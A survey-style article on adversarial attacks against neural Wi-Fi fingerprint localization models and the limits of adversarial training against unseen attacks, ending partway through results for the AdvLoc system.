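# Adversarial training of neural localization models, and its limits against unseen attacks

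## Locating a device with a neural classifier, and how an attacker misleads it

A neural localization model is a neural network that estimates a device's position from the radio signals the device sends or receives. Developers train it on signals recorded at known places, usually inside a building, where satellite positioning works badly or not at all. An attacker can make the network report the wrong place by altering its input slightly in the right direction, a weakness that image classifiers share. The defence researchers have most often tried is adversarial training, in which the developer alters signals in the same way, labels them with the correct positions, and trains the network on them before deploying it.

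### Fingerprints in place of satellites

A satellite receiver needs an unobstructed path to several satellites at once (Huang, Gönültaş and colleagues, 2022, *Attacking and Defending Deep-Learning-Based Off-Device Wireless Positioning Systems*). A smartphone under an open sky typically locates itself to within 4.9 metres, according to the US government's page *GPS Accuracy*, which lists indoor use, blocked signals and reflections from walls among the common causes of error. The signal is 100 to 1,000 times weaker indoors than outside, according to the trade magazine GIM International, and concrete blocks it.

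Buildings are full of other transmitters, especially Wi-Fi access points. In principle, a system could measure how long their signals travel, or the direction they arrive from, and calculate the device's position by geometry. This requires closely synchronised clocks, calibrated antennas and, usually, a clear line between transmitter and receiver. Indoors, signals also bounce off walls and furniture and reach the receiver along many paths of different lengths (multipath), which makes the calculated position inaccurate.

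Fingerprinting identifies a place by its mixture of direct and reflected signals, which differs from place to place. *AI-driven Wireless Positioning* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in two stages. In the offline stage, someone takes a device to surveyed places, called training spots, and records a fingerprint at each. A fingerprint is the set of radio measurements at a spot, stored with its coordinates. A neural network then learns to connect measurements with places. In the online stage, the device is at an unknown location. The system takes a new measurement, and the trained network estimates the device's position from it.

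The survey is expensive, and its results become outdated. For *Spatial and Temporal Generalization of CSI-based Neural Positioning*, Müller, Zumegen and colleagues (2026) recorded the same office twice, one week apart. In between, ordinary laboratory work had slightly shifted the access points and other objects. A network trained on one week's data did significantly worse on the other's, even though nobody was attacking it. Any measurement of an attack therefore has to start from the clean error, which is the distance between the true and estimated positions when all the signals are genuine.

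Wi-Fi fingerprints mostly consist of one of two measurements. One is the received signal strength indicator (RSSI), a single number per access point for how strongly the device receives its signal. The units are arbitrary. For example, Atheros chips use a scale from 0 to 60 and Cisco's use 0 to 100, according to *A Survey of Indoor Localization Systems and Technologies* (Zafari, Gkelias and Leung, 2017). An RSSI fingerprint is a list of these numbers. The public dataset used in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Floor Classification and Indoor Localization* (Patil, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covers three buildings with 520 access points in total, so each fingerprint has 520 entries.

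Channel state information (CSI) is much finer. Wi-Fi divides its channel into narrow frequencies, or subcarriers, and on each of them the transmitter sends a training symbol s that the receiver already knows. The receiver picks up some altered version y and divides one by the other:

h = y / s

The result h is a complex number. Its amplitude shows how much the signal weakened on that subcarrier, and its phase shows how far the wave shifted in its cycle. A standard 20 MHz channel has 56 subcarriers, according to *A Survey of Commodity WiFi Sensing in 10 Years* (2021). The Intel 5300 network card makes 30 of them readable, and the system in *CSI-based Fingerprinting for Indoor Localization* (2016) uses those. With three receiving antennas, this gives 90 complex numbers, whereas RSSI would give one strength reading for the whole channel.

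A receiver also needs CSI to undo the channel's distortions and decode the data, so a device cannot communicate normally without revealing its CSI.

### From position to class and back

*FPNet* (2026) divides the field into two common formulations, regression and classification. A regression network outputs coordinates directly, since position is a continuous quantity. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of places, which may be the training spots or the cells of a grid laid over the area. One of Müller and colleagues' two networks uses a grid of 22 × 22 points, so it has 484 outputs. Patil and colleagues built one network of each kind, a classifier for the 13 floors of their three buildings and a regression network for longitude and latitude.

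A classifier with N places ends in N raw scores z₁ … z_N. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a fingerprint from spot y, this loss is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to that spot. The loss is 0.22 when p_y is 0.8 and 1.20 when p_y is 0.3, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

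Taking the most probable spot as the answer would tie every estimate to a place somebody has surveyed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Indoor Localization With Channel State Information Tensors*, instead read the softmax outputs as degrees of similarity between the unknown place and each training spot, and average the spots' coordinates tᵢ with those weights:

T = Σ tᵢ pᵢ

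A device halfway between two spots should resemble both, and the average then falls between them.

The weights in this formula are never negative and always sum to one, so no attack on the network's input can push the estimate T outside the area that the spots enclose. Along a corridor, that area is the stretch between the first spot and the last. In a room, it is the convex hull of the spots, the shape a string would make if pulled tight around the outermost ones. Huang and colleagues, who used the same kind of average over grid points, saw the error under attack level off for this reason, at a bound of roughly 600 metres in an outdoor area. Their indoor test area measured 4.2 by 2.9 metres. If the grid covers just that rectangle, the largest possible error is its diagonal, about 5.1 metres. A small error under attack can therefore result from a small room as well as from a robust network.

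Not all networks that output coordinates have this protection. Patil and colleagues' regression network ends in a linear layer, which can produce any number. Müller and colleagues' second network does have it, because a final squashing function confines its coordinates to a rectangle.

The table shows how an attack could change such an average when three training spots lie on a line at 0, 1.8 and 3.6 metres and the device is exactly at the middle one. (Wang and colleagues also spaced their spots 1.8 metres apart.) The first row gives the clean answer, and the others give answers an attack might produce.

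| Probabilities at 0, 1.8 and 3.6 m | Most probable spot | Estimate T | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.8 m (correct) | 1.8 m | 0 m |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 m (wrong) | 0.9 m | 0.9 m |
| 0.05, 0.50, 0.45 | 1.8 m (correct) | 2.52 m | 0.72 m |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | three-way tie | 1.8 m | 0 m |

In the second row, the label is wrong, so the attack has succeeded completely by the standard of classification. But the estimate has moved only 0.9 metres, half the distance between neighbouring spots, which would hardly matter for many purposes. In the third row, the label is still correct, but the estimate is off by nearly as much. In the last row, the attack has removed all information about the device's location from the network's output, yet the distance error is zero, because the network then reports the middle of the area, where the device happens to be. A study of an attack or a defence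 needs to report label accuracy and distance error separately, because they measure different things.

Another, more practical reason is that a device in use seldom stands on a training spot. Wang and colleagues describe a device between points A and B whose data are labeled A. If the network predicts B, it would be unfair to count that as a mistake. So they measure label accuracy only on new recordings made at the training spots, and use distance error for recordings made elsewhere.

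Errors measured as distances need a baseline for comparison. Müller and colleagues provide a sensible one, the error of a system that ignores the signal and always answers with the point that has the smallest total distance to all the training positions. A network that does no better than this under attack is useless for localization while the attack lasts.

### What counts as a small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make the network answer wrongly. If x is the clean fingerprint and η is the alteration, called a perturbation, the network receives x + η. Patil and colleagues describe the attack as the reverse of training. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small on fixed data, while the attacker keeps the trained weights fixed and looks for an η that makes the loss large, usually by following the loss's gradient, which is its slope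 with respect to each input value.

Without some limit on η the problem has no interesting answer. An attacker who may change anything can delete the fingerprint and paste in one from the other end of the building, and no network that sees only the fingerprint could tell. Hence the perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the size of η under a stated norm, that is, a stated way of measuring size. Two norms are common:

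- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. A budget of ε allows every value to move by up to ε.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total, and the attacker may spread it thinly or spend it in one place.

Shifting every entry of a 520-entry fingerprint by 0.02 gives a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 0.02 and an L2 norm of 0.02 × √520, or about 0.46. Changing only one entry by 0.46 gives the same L2 norm but an L∞ norm 23 times as large. A network could well withstand the first perturbation and fail on the second, so a value of ε means little without the norm and the way the developer scaled the inputs.

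Very small changes to the input can mislead a classifier. With a budget of ε = 0.02, an attack that takes a single step along the gradient cut the accuracy of Patil and colleagues' undefended floor classifier from 0.98 to 0.093 on validation data, and from 0.81 to 0.059 on test data collected four months later. Random guessing among the 13 floors would give about 0.077. The signal strengths run from −104 to 0 decibel-milliwatts before scaling, so if the scaled range is 0 to 1, the attack changed each reading by about two decibels.

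Some radio attacks define their budgets differently, because the attacker manipulates a transmission and can't directly set the network's input values. Huang and colleagues fix the power of the altering sequence and vary its length. *Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports the strength of the perturbation relative to the signal, about −18 decibels. Neither measure converts simply into an ε on the network's input.

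With a budget, one can also state what a defence should achieve. *Sec5GLoc* (2025), a proposal for secure positioning in 5G networks, defines the goal as an estimator with the smallest possible error under the worst perturbation that the budget permits. This standard is demanding because it covers perturbations found by any method, including methods nobody has thought of yet, while an experiment can try only some methods.

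### What the attacker knows and where the change gets in

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network and its weights, and can therefore compute the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs to the network and collect its answers. Black-box attackers usually train a substitute network on those answers, carry out a white-box attack on the substitute, and hope that the perturbation transfers to the original network. Wang and colleagues did this with a 50-layer substitute for an 18-layer network.

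The attacker in Xiao and colleagues' study has the full model but cannot see the CSI that the access point measures. It instead listens to the access point's broadcasts, computes the CSI in the opposite direction, and uses that to approximate the access point's measurement. This works because signals travelling either way between the same two places are affected by much the same walls.

Wang and colleagues name three places where a perturbation can enter: the transmitter, the radio channel and the receiver. In their set-up, the access point transmits and the user's device measures the signal. They consider access points comparatively well guarded. The radio channel is easier to reach, but it distorts whatever the attacker sends through it. They choose the third route, in which malware on the user's device edits the CSI after it is measured and before it reaches the network. This gives the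 attacker the most freedom, because the malware can change every number in the input without the channel distorting the changes.

In other systems, the device transmits, the access point or base station measures the signal, and the operator owns the network. The attacker is likely to control only the transmitter, and so can influence the input only through the signal the device sends. Physical constraints on that signal rule out many of the perturbations available to malware.

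An attacker who puts malware on a phone wants to deceive its owner. An attacker outside a building may want their device to appear inside it, because some access points serve only clients within a certain area (geofencing). Xiao and colleagues also consider one device that poses as many clients in different places to use up bandwidth. For purposes like these, the attacker needs a targeted attack, which moves the estimate to a chosen spot, rather than an untargeted one, which moves it anywhere far from the true location.

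An untargeted attack is enough for a user who does not want to be located. Huang and colleagues write from this user's point of view. An operator, or a stranger within radio range, can work out a device's position from its CSI without asking, and the record of positions may show which bars its owner visits, whether they attend a specialised clinic, and when their home is empty. The owner cannot communicate without revealing CSI, but they can distort it. In this case, adversarial training helps the operator track someone who is trying to avoid being tracked.

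In all of these cases, the developer must choose an attack method, norm, budget and point of entry to produce altered signals for training. The attacker chooses later and may choose differently. A matched attack uses the same method and budget as in training, while an unseen attack differs in method, norm, budget or point of entry. Good results on matched attacks don't show whether a network will resist unseen ones. The network may have come to rely on features of the signal that small changes cannot easily disturb, in which case other attacks should also fail. Or it may have learned to handle only the particular patterns that one method produces, in which case an attacker using another method could mislead it about as easily as before.

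## How adversarial training works and which attacks it covers

Adversarial training and the attacks used in the localization studies both come from research on image recognition. The three most common attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the momentum iterative method (MIM).

### Three ways of following the gradient

FGSM needs only one gradient calculation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined its perturbation as

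η = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here L(θ, x, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on an input x with correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per input value, and the entry is positive if raising that value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so the attack moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If a value falls outside the possible range, the attacker clips it back, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes for pixels.

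Suppose a classifier has to tell spot A from spot B using two signal strengths, standardised so that 0 is the average reading. It multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the results, and answers A if this score is positive and B if it is negative. With weights (2, −1), a fingerprint of (0.35, 0.25) from spot A scores 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, so the classifier correctly answers A. An attacker who can change each reading by up to ε = 0.3 reduces the score by lowering the first reading and raising the second. The fingerprint becomes (0.05, 0.55) and the score becomes 0.10 − 0.55 = −0.45, so the classifier answers B.

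The score fell by 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9. For any linear score, the fall is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, written ‖w‖₁, and no other perturbation within the same L∞ budget lowers the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why tiny changes can fool a model. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though no single reading moves by more than ε. Random noise is much less harmful because its effects mostly cancel out. If a fingerprint has 520 entries with weights of equal size m, random shifts of ±ε typically move the score by about √520 × εm ≈ 23εm, while FGSM moves it by 520εm.

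A neural network is only roughly linear, and only close to the input where the attacker measured the gradient. PGD therefore takes several smaller steps and measures again after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α. If a value has moved more than ε from its clean reading, the projection Π sets it back to that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) started PGD from a random point within ε of the clean input. For handwritten digits, it used 40 steps with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.3. An attacker can also restart from several random points and keep the most damaging result.

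Without the random start, and with α set to ε divided by the number of steps, the attack is usually called iterative FGSM. It needs no projection because its steps can't exceed the budget in total (*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, 2025). Papers don't use these names consistently. For example, Wang and colleagues give a formula for PGD that starts at the clean input and divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking signs, so readings with larger gradients change more.

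MIM adds a memory of earlier steps. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, wrote it as

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The running total g starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. With μ = 0, the method is iterative FGSM. Dividing by the gradient's norm stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total.

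The momentum matters most when the attacker prepares the perturbation on a substitute network, because plain iteration tends to fit the perturbation to details of that network. Dong and colleagues made adversarial photographs using the image classifier Inception v3 and tested them on another, Inception v4. FGSM fooled Inception v4 28.2% of the time, iterative FGSM 22.8% and MIM 48.8%. On Inception v3 itself, both iterative attacks always succeeded, while FGSM succeeded 72.3% of the time.

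### Two training objectives

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and altered inputs, with the loss

γ · L(x) + (1 − γ) · L(x + η)

where L(x) is short for the loss on input x with its correct label, η is the FGSM perturbation and γ is the weight on the clean data. They set γ to 0.5 and didn't feel the need to try other values. Wang and colleagues later used the same loss and the same γ for Wi-Fi localization.

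On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, this training cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random shifts of ±ε left the error at 86.2%, so the improvement clearly depended on perturbing the images in a harmful direction. The adversarially trained network was still confident in its remaining mistakes, at 81.4% on average.

Mądry and colleagues began instead from the property they wanted the finished network to have:

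min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations, such as all those with an L∞ norm of at most ε, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum to find the most harmful permitted perturbation, and the developer solves the outer minimum to find weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. The objective has no separate term for clean data, but S includes the zero perturbation, so the loss on a clean input can never exceed the worst-case loss for that input.

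If the worst-case loss for an input is small enough, no perturbation in S can make the network misclassify that input. But nobody can compute the worst-case loss exactly for a large network, so developers run PGD and treat the loss it finds as the maximum.

Mądry and colleagues gave some evidence that this is reasonable. For each of five images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only the gradient of the loss would find perturbations with much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated ones might exist.

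Whichever objective the developer uses, one training step looks like this:

1. The training program draws a small batch of fingerprints with their labels.
2. It holds the current weights fixed and runs the chosen attack on the fingerprints.
3. It gives each altered fingerprint the label of the original, since the device has not moved.
4. It calculates the loss on the altered fingerprints, or on altered and clean ones together, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it.

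The network has changed slightly by the next batch, so step 2 produces different perturbations. This takes much more computation than ordinary training. In their experiments on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps, each of which needs its own gradient calculation. With the weight update, that makes about eight gradient calculations per batch instead of one.

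It takes less computation to attack the undefended network once, add the results to the training data, and train as usual. The two-input classifier shows how this can fail. FGSM against the original weights produced the fingerprint (0.05, 0.55). Suppose that training on this fixed example leads to the weights (1, 2). The clean score is now 0.85, and the score on the old adversarial example is higher, at 1.15. But a fresh FGSM attack lowers both readings, since both weights are now positive, and the score drops to −0.05. The classifier now resists the old adversarial example but is still as sensitive to a new attack, because ‖w‖₁ is still 3.

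Adding examples from other networks can still be useful. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) adds perturbations from separate, pretrained models to the training data and reports better resistance to attacks transferred from models not used in training. Mądry and colleagues replied that an attacker who knows the weights of a network trained this way can still reliably mislead it with PGD.

### What the training covers

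With examples regenerated at every step, training has to deal with the classifier's current weaknesses. For a fingerprint from spot A, the worst-case loss of the two-input classifier (in its standard form, logistic regression) is

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x))

The developer can reduce it by raising the clean score w·x or by shrinking ‖w‖₁. Robust training might therefore produce the weights (1.5, 0.1), which make the model rely almost entirely on the first reading. The table compares them with the original weights under FGSM and an L2 attack. The L2 attack moves the fingerprint straight towards the boundary between A and B by 0.424, the Euclidean length of the FGSM perturbation (0.3 × √2).

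| Weights | Clean score | After FGSM, ε = 0.3 | After L2 attack, length 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| (1.5, 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.07 | −0.09 |

FGSM no longer changes the answer, but the L2 attack does, lowering the score by 0.424 × √(1.5² + 0.1²), or about 0.64. Nearly all of the L2 perturbation falls on the first reading, which changes by 0.42. Training did not include changes that large in a single reading.

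An L2 attack of length 0.3 would fail because it can't change any reading by more than 0.3, so it stays within the set of perturbations used in training. FGSM itself would succeed with a slightly larger budget, because the score is −0.01 at ε = 0.35. The training protects against a set of perturbations, here all those that change each reading by at most 0.3, whatever norm or method the attacker uses to choose one.

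When training a neural network, the developer can only search the set of allowed perturbations imperfectly. An unseen attack can succeed by using a perturbation outside the set, or by finding one inside it that the training attack missed.

### Attacks built on other principles

DeepFool has no budget. It looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. For a linear score the answer is exact:

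η = −(w·x / ‖w‖₂²) · w

DeepFool treats a neural network as linear around the current input, moves the input to the decision boundary this approximation predicts, and repeats until the label changes. According to Wang and colleagues, its perturbations are five times smaller than FGSM's on two standard image datasets.

DeepFool stops only when it has fooled the network, so the length of the perturbation is more informative than the network's accuracy under this attack. On this fingerprint, DeepFool needs a perturbation of length 0.20 to fool the two-input classifier with its original weights, and 0.37 with its robust weights. Training nearly doubled the length needed, although accuracy is zero in both cases.

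The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), also looks for a small perturbation, and it can aim for a particular wrong label t. Its L2 version minimises

‖η‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ )

where the z are the network's raw scores for x + η. The second term shrinks as t overtakes its strongest competitor, and stops shrinking once t leads by κ. A larger κ therefore gives a more confident wrong answer. The constant c sets the balance between a small perturbation and a successful one. Wang and colleagues note that this takes far longer to compute than FGSM, PGD, MIM or DeepFool.

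The spatial transformation attack adds nothing to the input values and moves them to new places. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated an image by an angle θ and shifted it by (δu, δv), so that a pixel at (u, v) goes to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

A slightly rotated photograph looks almost the same to a person, but many of its pixel values change a lot, so it can lie far outside any small L∞ or L2 budget. Applying the same rotation to a table of channel state information (CSI) moves measurements to other cells. Malware could edit the table this way, but it is hard to see what change in a radio channel would have the same effect.

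The localization literature often describes a defence as effective against "first-order" attacks. The term can mislead, because in these papers it covers only the FGSM family. Mądry and colleagues define it more broadly, as any attack that relies only on gradients. That includes DeepFool, which uses the gradient for its linear approximation, and Carlini-Wagner, whose optimization problem is usually solved by gradient descent. Wang and colleagues reserve the term for FGSM, PGD and MIM, and call DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner "optimization-based".

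### Perturbations that training missed

Early experiments on image models showed that a one-step attack can search the set of allowed perturbations poorly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Their training attack was a one-step variant of FGSM that pushes each image towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They tested the network on the same attack and on two iterative attacks with the same budgets. The accuracies below are for ε = 16, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

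| Test attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards least likely label | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Several steps towards least likely label | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The defence looks almost perfect against the attack used in training but gives no protection against iterative attacks, even though their perturbations stay within the same size limit. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples but saw no benefit. They thought the network might have been too small.

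They found a second problem when they used FGSM for both training and testing. At ε = 8 the network classified 88.7% of the adversarial images correctly but only 76.6% of the clean ones, although an attack should lower accuracy. Their explanation, which they called label leaking, is that FGSM uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation in such a simple way that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. In their experiments the effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, and also when the attack took several steps.

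*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation because it reports the same effect without the true labels. In that paper, one-step training had changed the loss around the images so much that a small step along the gradient's signs reduced the loss. In both accounts, one-step training causes the effect, and the warning sign in a results table is accuracy under attack that exceeds clean accuracy or rises as the budget grows. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that starting the one-step attack from a random point during training effectively prevented label leaking.

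Mądry and colleagues saw a more general version of the failure. Networks they trained on FGSM examples with a large ε did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. With a small ε, the loss was often nearly linear across the allowed perturbations, so FGSM found much the same ones as PGD and was a reasonable choice for training. In a sudden form of this failure, now called catastrophic overfitting, a network's accuracy against PGD collapses partway through one-step training while its accuracy against FGSM stays high.

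*Ensemble Adversarial Training* gives a mathematical reason, which is that one-step training has a degenerate solution. In this solution, a case of gradient masking, the loss curves so sharply near the data that a linear approximation no longer predicts it. The training loss is then low because FGSM, which relies on that approximation, has become a weak attack, while harmful perturbations remain.

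Training with PGD gave much better results. On CIFAR10, with ε = 8 in both training and testing, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 56.1% under FGSM. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step version. Under an attack that used PGD to minimise Carlini and Wagner's loss within the same budget, accuracy was 46.8%, about the same as under the longer PGD attack, even though that loss was not used in training. This is expected under the min-max argument when the training attack searches the set well. The network was still far from safe, since more than half the images had a harmful perturbation within the budget.

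An attacker without access to the weights has to rely on transfer, which for a while looked like a real obstacle. Kurakin and colleagues found that the iterative attacks that broke their defence also transferred less well between networks, and called this an indirect protection. MIM removed some of this protection. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 image models, found that perturbations prepared on adversarially trained networks transfer significantly better than those prepared on ordinary ones. The same paper still calls adversarial training the most reliable defence, but an attacker can also use it to train a robust substitute and attack other people's networks with that.

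### Perturbations outside the training set

The smallest change an attacker can make to the training attack is to use a different budget ε. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that a network trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that ε, so they drew a new one at random for every image. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, networks were at least as accurate against a smaller ε as against the one used in training. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply when ε was just above the training value.

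*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained image networks with PGD at several budgets and found that robustness from one budget still carried over poorly to others. Networks trained with a small budget failed against strong attacks. Training with a large budget reduced accuracy on clean images and under weak attacks, where a network trained for the smaller budget did better, so a developer can't simply choose a very large ε to be safe. The paper also describes the improvement across budgets from TRADES and MART, two well-known replacements for the training loss, as only marginal.

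The effect of changing the norm is harder to predict. Mądry and colleagues' digit network, trained only against L∞ perturbations, stayed fairly accurate under L2 perturbations of size up to 4.5, some of which were large enough to confuse a person. However, the test used only PGD, and a better search might have found more failures.

The obvious remedy is to train on several norms at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied the trade-offs this involves, both in theory and in experiments. One of their CIFAR10 settings combined an L∞ budget with an L1 budget, which limits the total size of all changes. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) offers a competing method and cautions that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from several random points, so the true accuracies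 of their networks could be lower than reported. Even if such training works as intended, it covers only the norms and budgets the developer chose.

Engstrom and colleagues tested networks against rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image, trying 775 combinations on each picture. The accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. They also tested networks trained with PGD under the L∞ norm, and concluded that resistance to changes in pixel values does not imply resistance to rotations and shifts. When they combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the effects added up.

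Their experiments also showed a weakness in PGD as a test. Following the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and shifts worked much worse than trying every combination, because the search got stuck on the loss's many local maxima. The regular pattern that Mądry and colleagues had found for pixel changes did not hold for rotations and shifts. A developer who relied on gradient search alone would have overestimated the network's robustness.

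Training on rotations and shifts did help. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. Combined with a vote over several transformed copies of the input at test time, this gave 56% accuracy on ImageNet under the full search, against 34% for training on random transformations. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found that such training, with an added penalty for inconsistent answers, outperformed networks whose architecture was designed to ignore rotation. In both studies, the developer knew in advance that the attacker would use rotations and shifts.

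Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested the case where the developer does not know which attack will be used. They built a set of attacks for ImageNet networks, four of them new, to differ from anything in training. They found that the defences of the time "provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks". They also argued that the usual L∞ tests are too narrow, since a real adversary has no reason to stay within a norm bound and can change methods once a defence is in place.

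Tests of this kind have since become more common. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains image networks under the L∞ norm only, using APGD, a refinement of PGD, and then tests them on clean images, attacks under three norms, and common distortions. It also warns that all of these perturbations are synthetic and that a gap remains between them and real-world conditions.

Some recent methods do better on distortions that were absent from training. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines several separately trained learners into one network, reports higher accuracy than other forms of adversarial training on images with unfamiliar changes such as altered brightness or blur. However, these changes were not chosen to mislead the network, as an attacker's would be.

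## AdvLoc: adversarial training on Wi-Fi channel measurements

In 2022, Wang and colleagues applied adversarial training to Wi-Fi localization with channel state information (CSI), to their knowledge for the first time. Their system, AdvLoc, is a fingerprinting classifier trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. They tested it against three attacks used in training (FGSM, MIM and PGD) and three that were not (DeepFool, L2 Carlini-Wagner and the spatial transformation attack). The abstract describes the defence as effective against first-order attacks, by which they mean the FGSM family. Their measurements support this claim for FGSM, but only partly for MIM and PGD.

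### A fingerprint made of three tables

AdvLoc's network receives a CSI tensor, a stack of three 30-by-30 tables with 2,700 values in total. Two of the tables contain estimated angles of arrival, and the third contains amplitudes. Wang, Wang and Mao (2020) built tensors of this shape for an earlier system, ResLoc, as described in *Indoor Fingerprinting With Bimodal CSI Tensors*. One dimension of each table covers the 30 subcarriers that the Intel 5300 card reports, and the other covers 30 consecutive packets, so a recording of 990 packets at one spot gives 33 tensors.

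The angles come from differences in phase. A wave arriving from the side reaches one antenna slightly before the next, so the two antennas record it at different points in its cycle. AdvLoc's three antennas are 2.68 cm apart, which is half a wavelength at 5.58 GHz. For a single plane wave and this spacing, the phase difference Δφ depends on the angle θ from straight ahead as

Δφ = π · sin θ

A phase difference of π/2 therefore means that the wave arrives 30 degrees off centre. In a cluttered room, many reflected waves arrive at once, and the computed angle may not be the direction of any of them. The angle is still useful as part of a fingerprint if it stays the same over time at a given place, and phase differences are fairly stable. In a laboratory, ResLoc's average error was 1.92 metres with amplitudes alone and 1.09 metres with both amplitudes and angles.

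AdvLoc passes the tensor to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. Its layers form small blocks, each with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The network has one output per training spot. AdvLoc estimates a position by averaging the spots' coordinates, weighted by these outputs.

Wang and colleagues tested the system in a corridor and a computer laboratory in the same university building. Each had a single access point and training spots 1.8 metres apart. The corridor is straight and empty, and the direct path from the access point dominates the signal. In the laboratory, tables, chairs and computer cases block most of the direct paths.

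### Three trained networks, each with its own test

In this study, malware edits the tensor on the user's device, which Wang and colleagues consider the easiest point of attack. Han, Huang and colleagues disagree in *Loki*, calling direct changes to the signal data unrealistic because they would require laborious work on low-level firmware or hardware.

Another weakness of the set-up is that the malware may not need an adversarial example. If the network also runs on the compromised device, the malware may be able to replace the estimated position directly. The attack makes more sense if the device sends its measurements to a server that calculates the position.

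Wang and colleagues varied the budget ε from 0.1 to 1. Judging by eye from pictures of the tensors, they found the changes negligible below 0.4 and obvious above 0.5. This criterion comes from research on photographs and is of little use for Wi-Fi, where people don't normally look at the input. They didn't convert ε into degrees or decibels, so it is hard to tell how much the signal changes.

They trained with the mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues, weighting clean and adversarial inputs equally. This produced three networks, named FGSM-AT, MIM-AT and PGD-AT after the attack used to train each one. They don't state the training ε or the number of steps in the iterative attacks.

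They then tested FGSM-AT against FGSM, MIM-AT against MIM, and PGD-AT against PGD, so the attacks matched those used in training, at least in method. The text gives results for only these three of the 18 possible pairings of three trained networks and six attacks. Without results for pairings such as FGSM-AT against PGD, the experiment does not establish whether training on one attack helps against another.

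### Accuracy returns at the training spots

Wang and colleagues used two sets of test data. For "verification", they made new recordings at the training spots, and for "online testing", they recorded at places that did not appear in training. The table gives their results for FGSM. The laboratory figures under attack are for ε = 1, while the corridor figures are averages over the budgets tested.

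| Measurement | Undefended, clean | Undefended, FGSM | FGSM-AT, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, accuracy at training spots | about 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Laboratory, error at training spots | 0.47 m | 2.08 m | 0.70 m |
| Laboratory, error at new spots | 2.28 m | 2.61 m | about 2.32 m |
| Corridor, error at new spots | 1.35 m | 1.52 m | 1.36 m |

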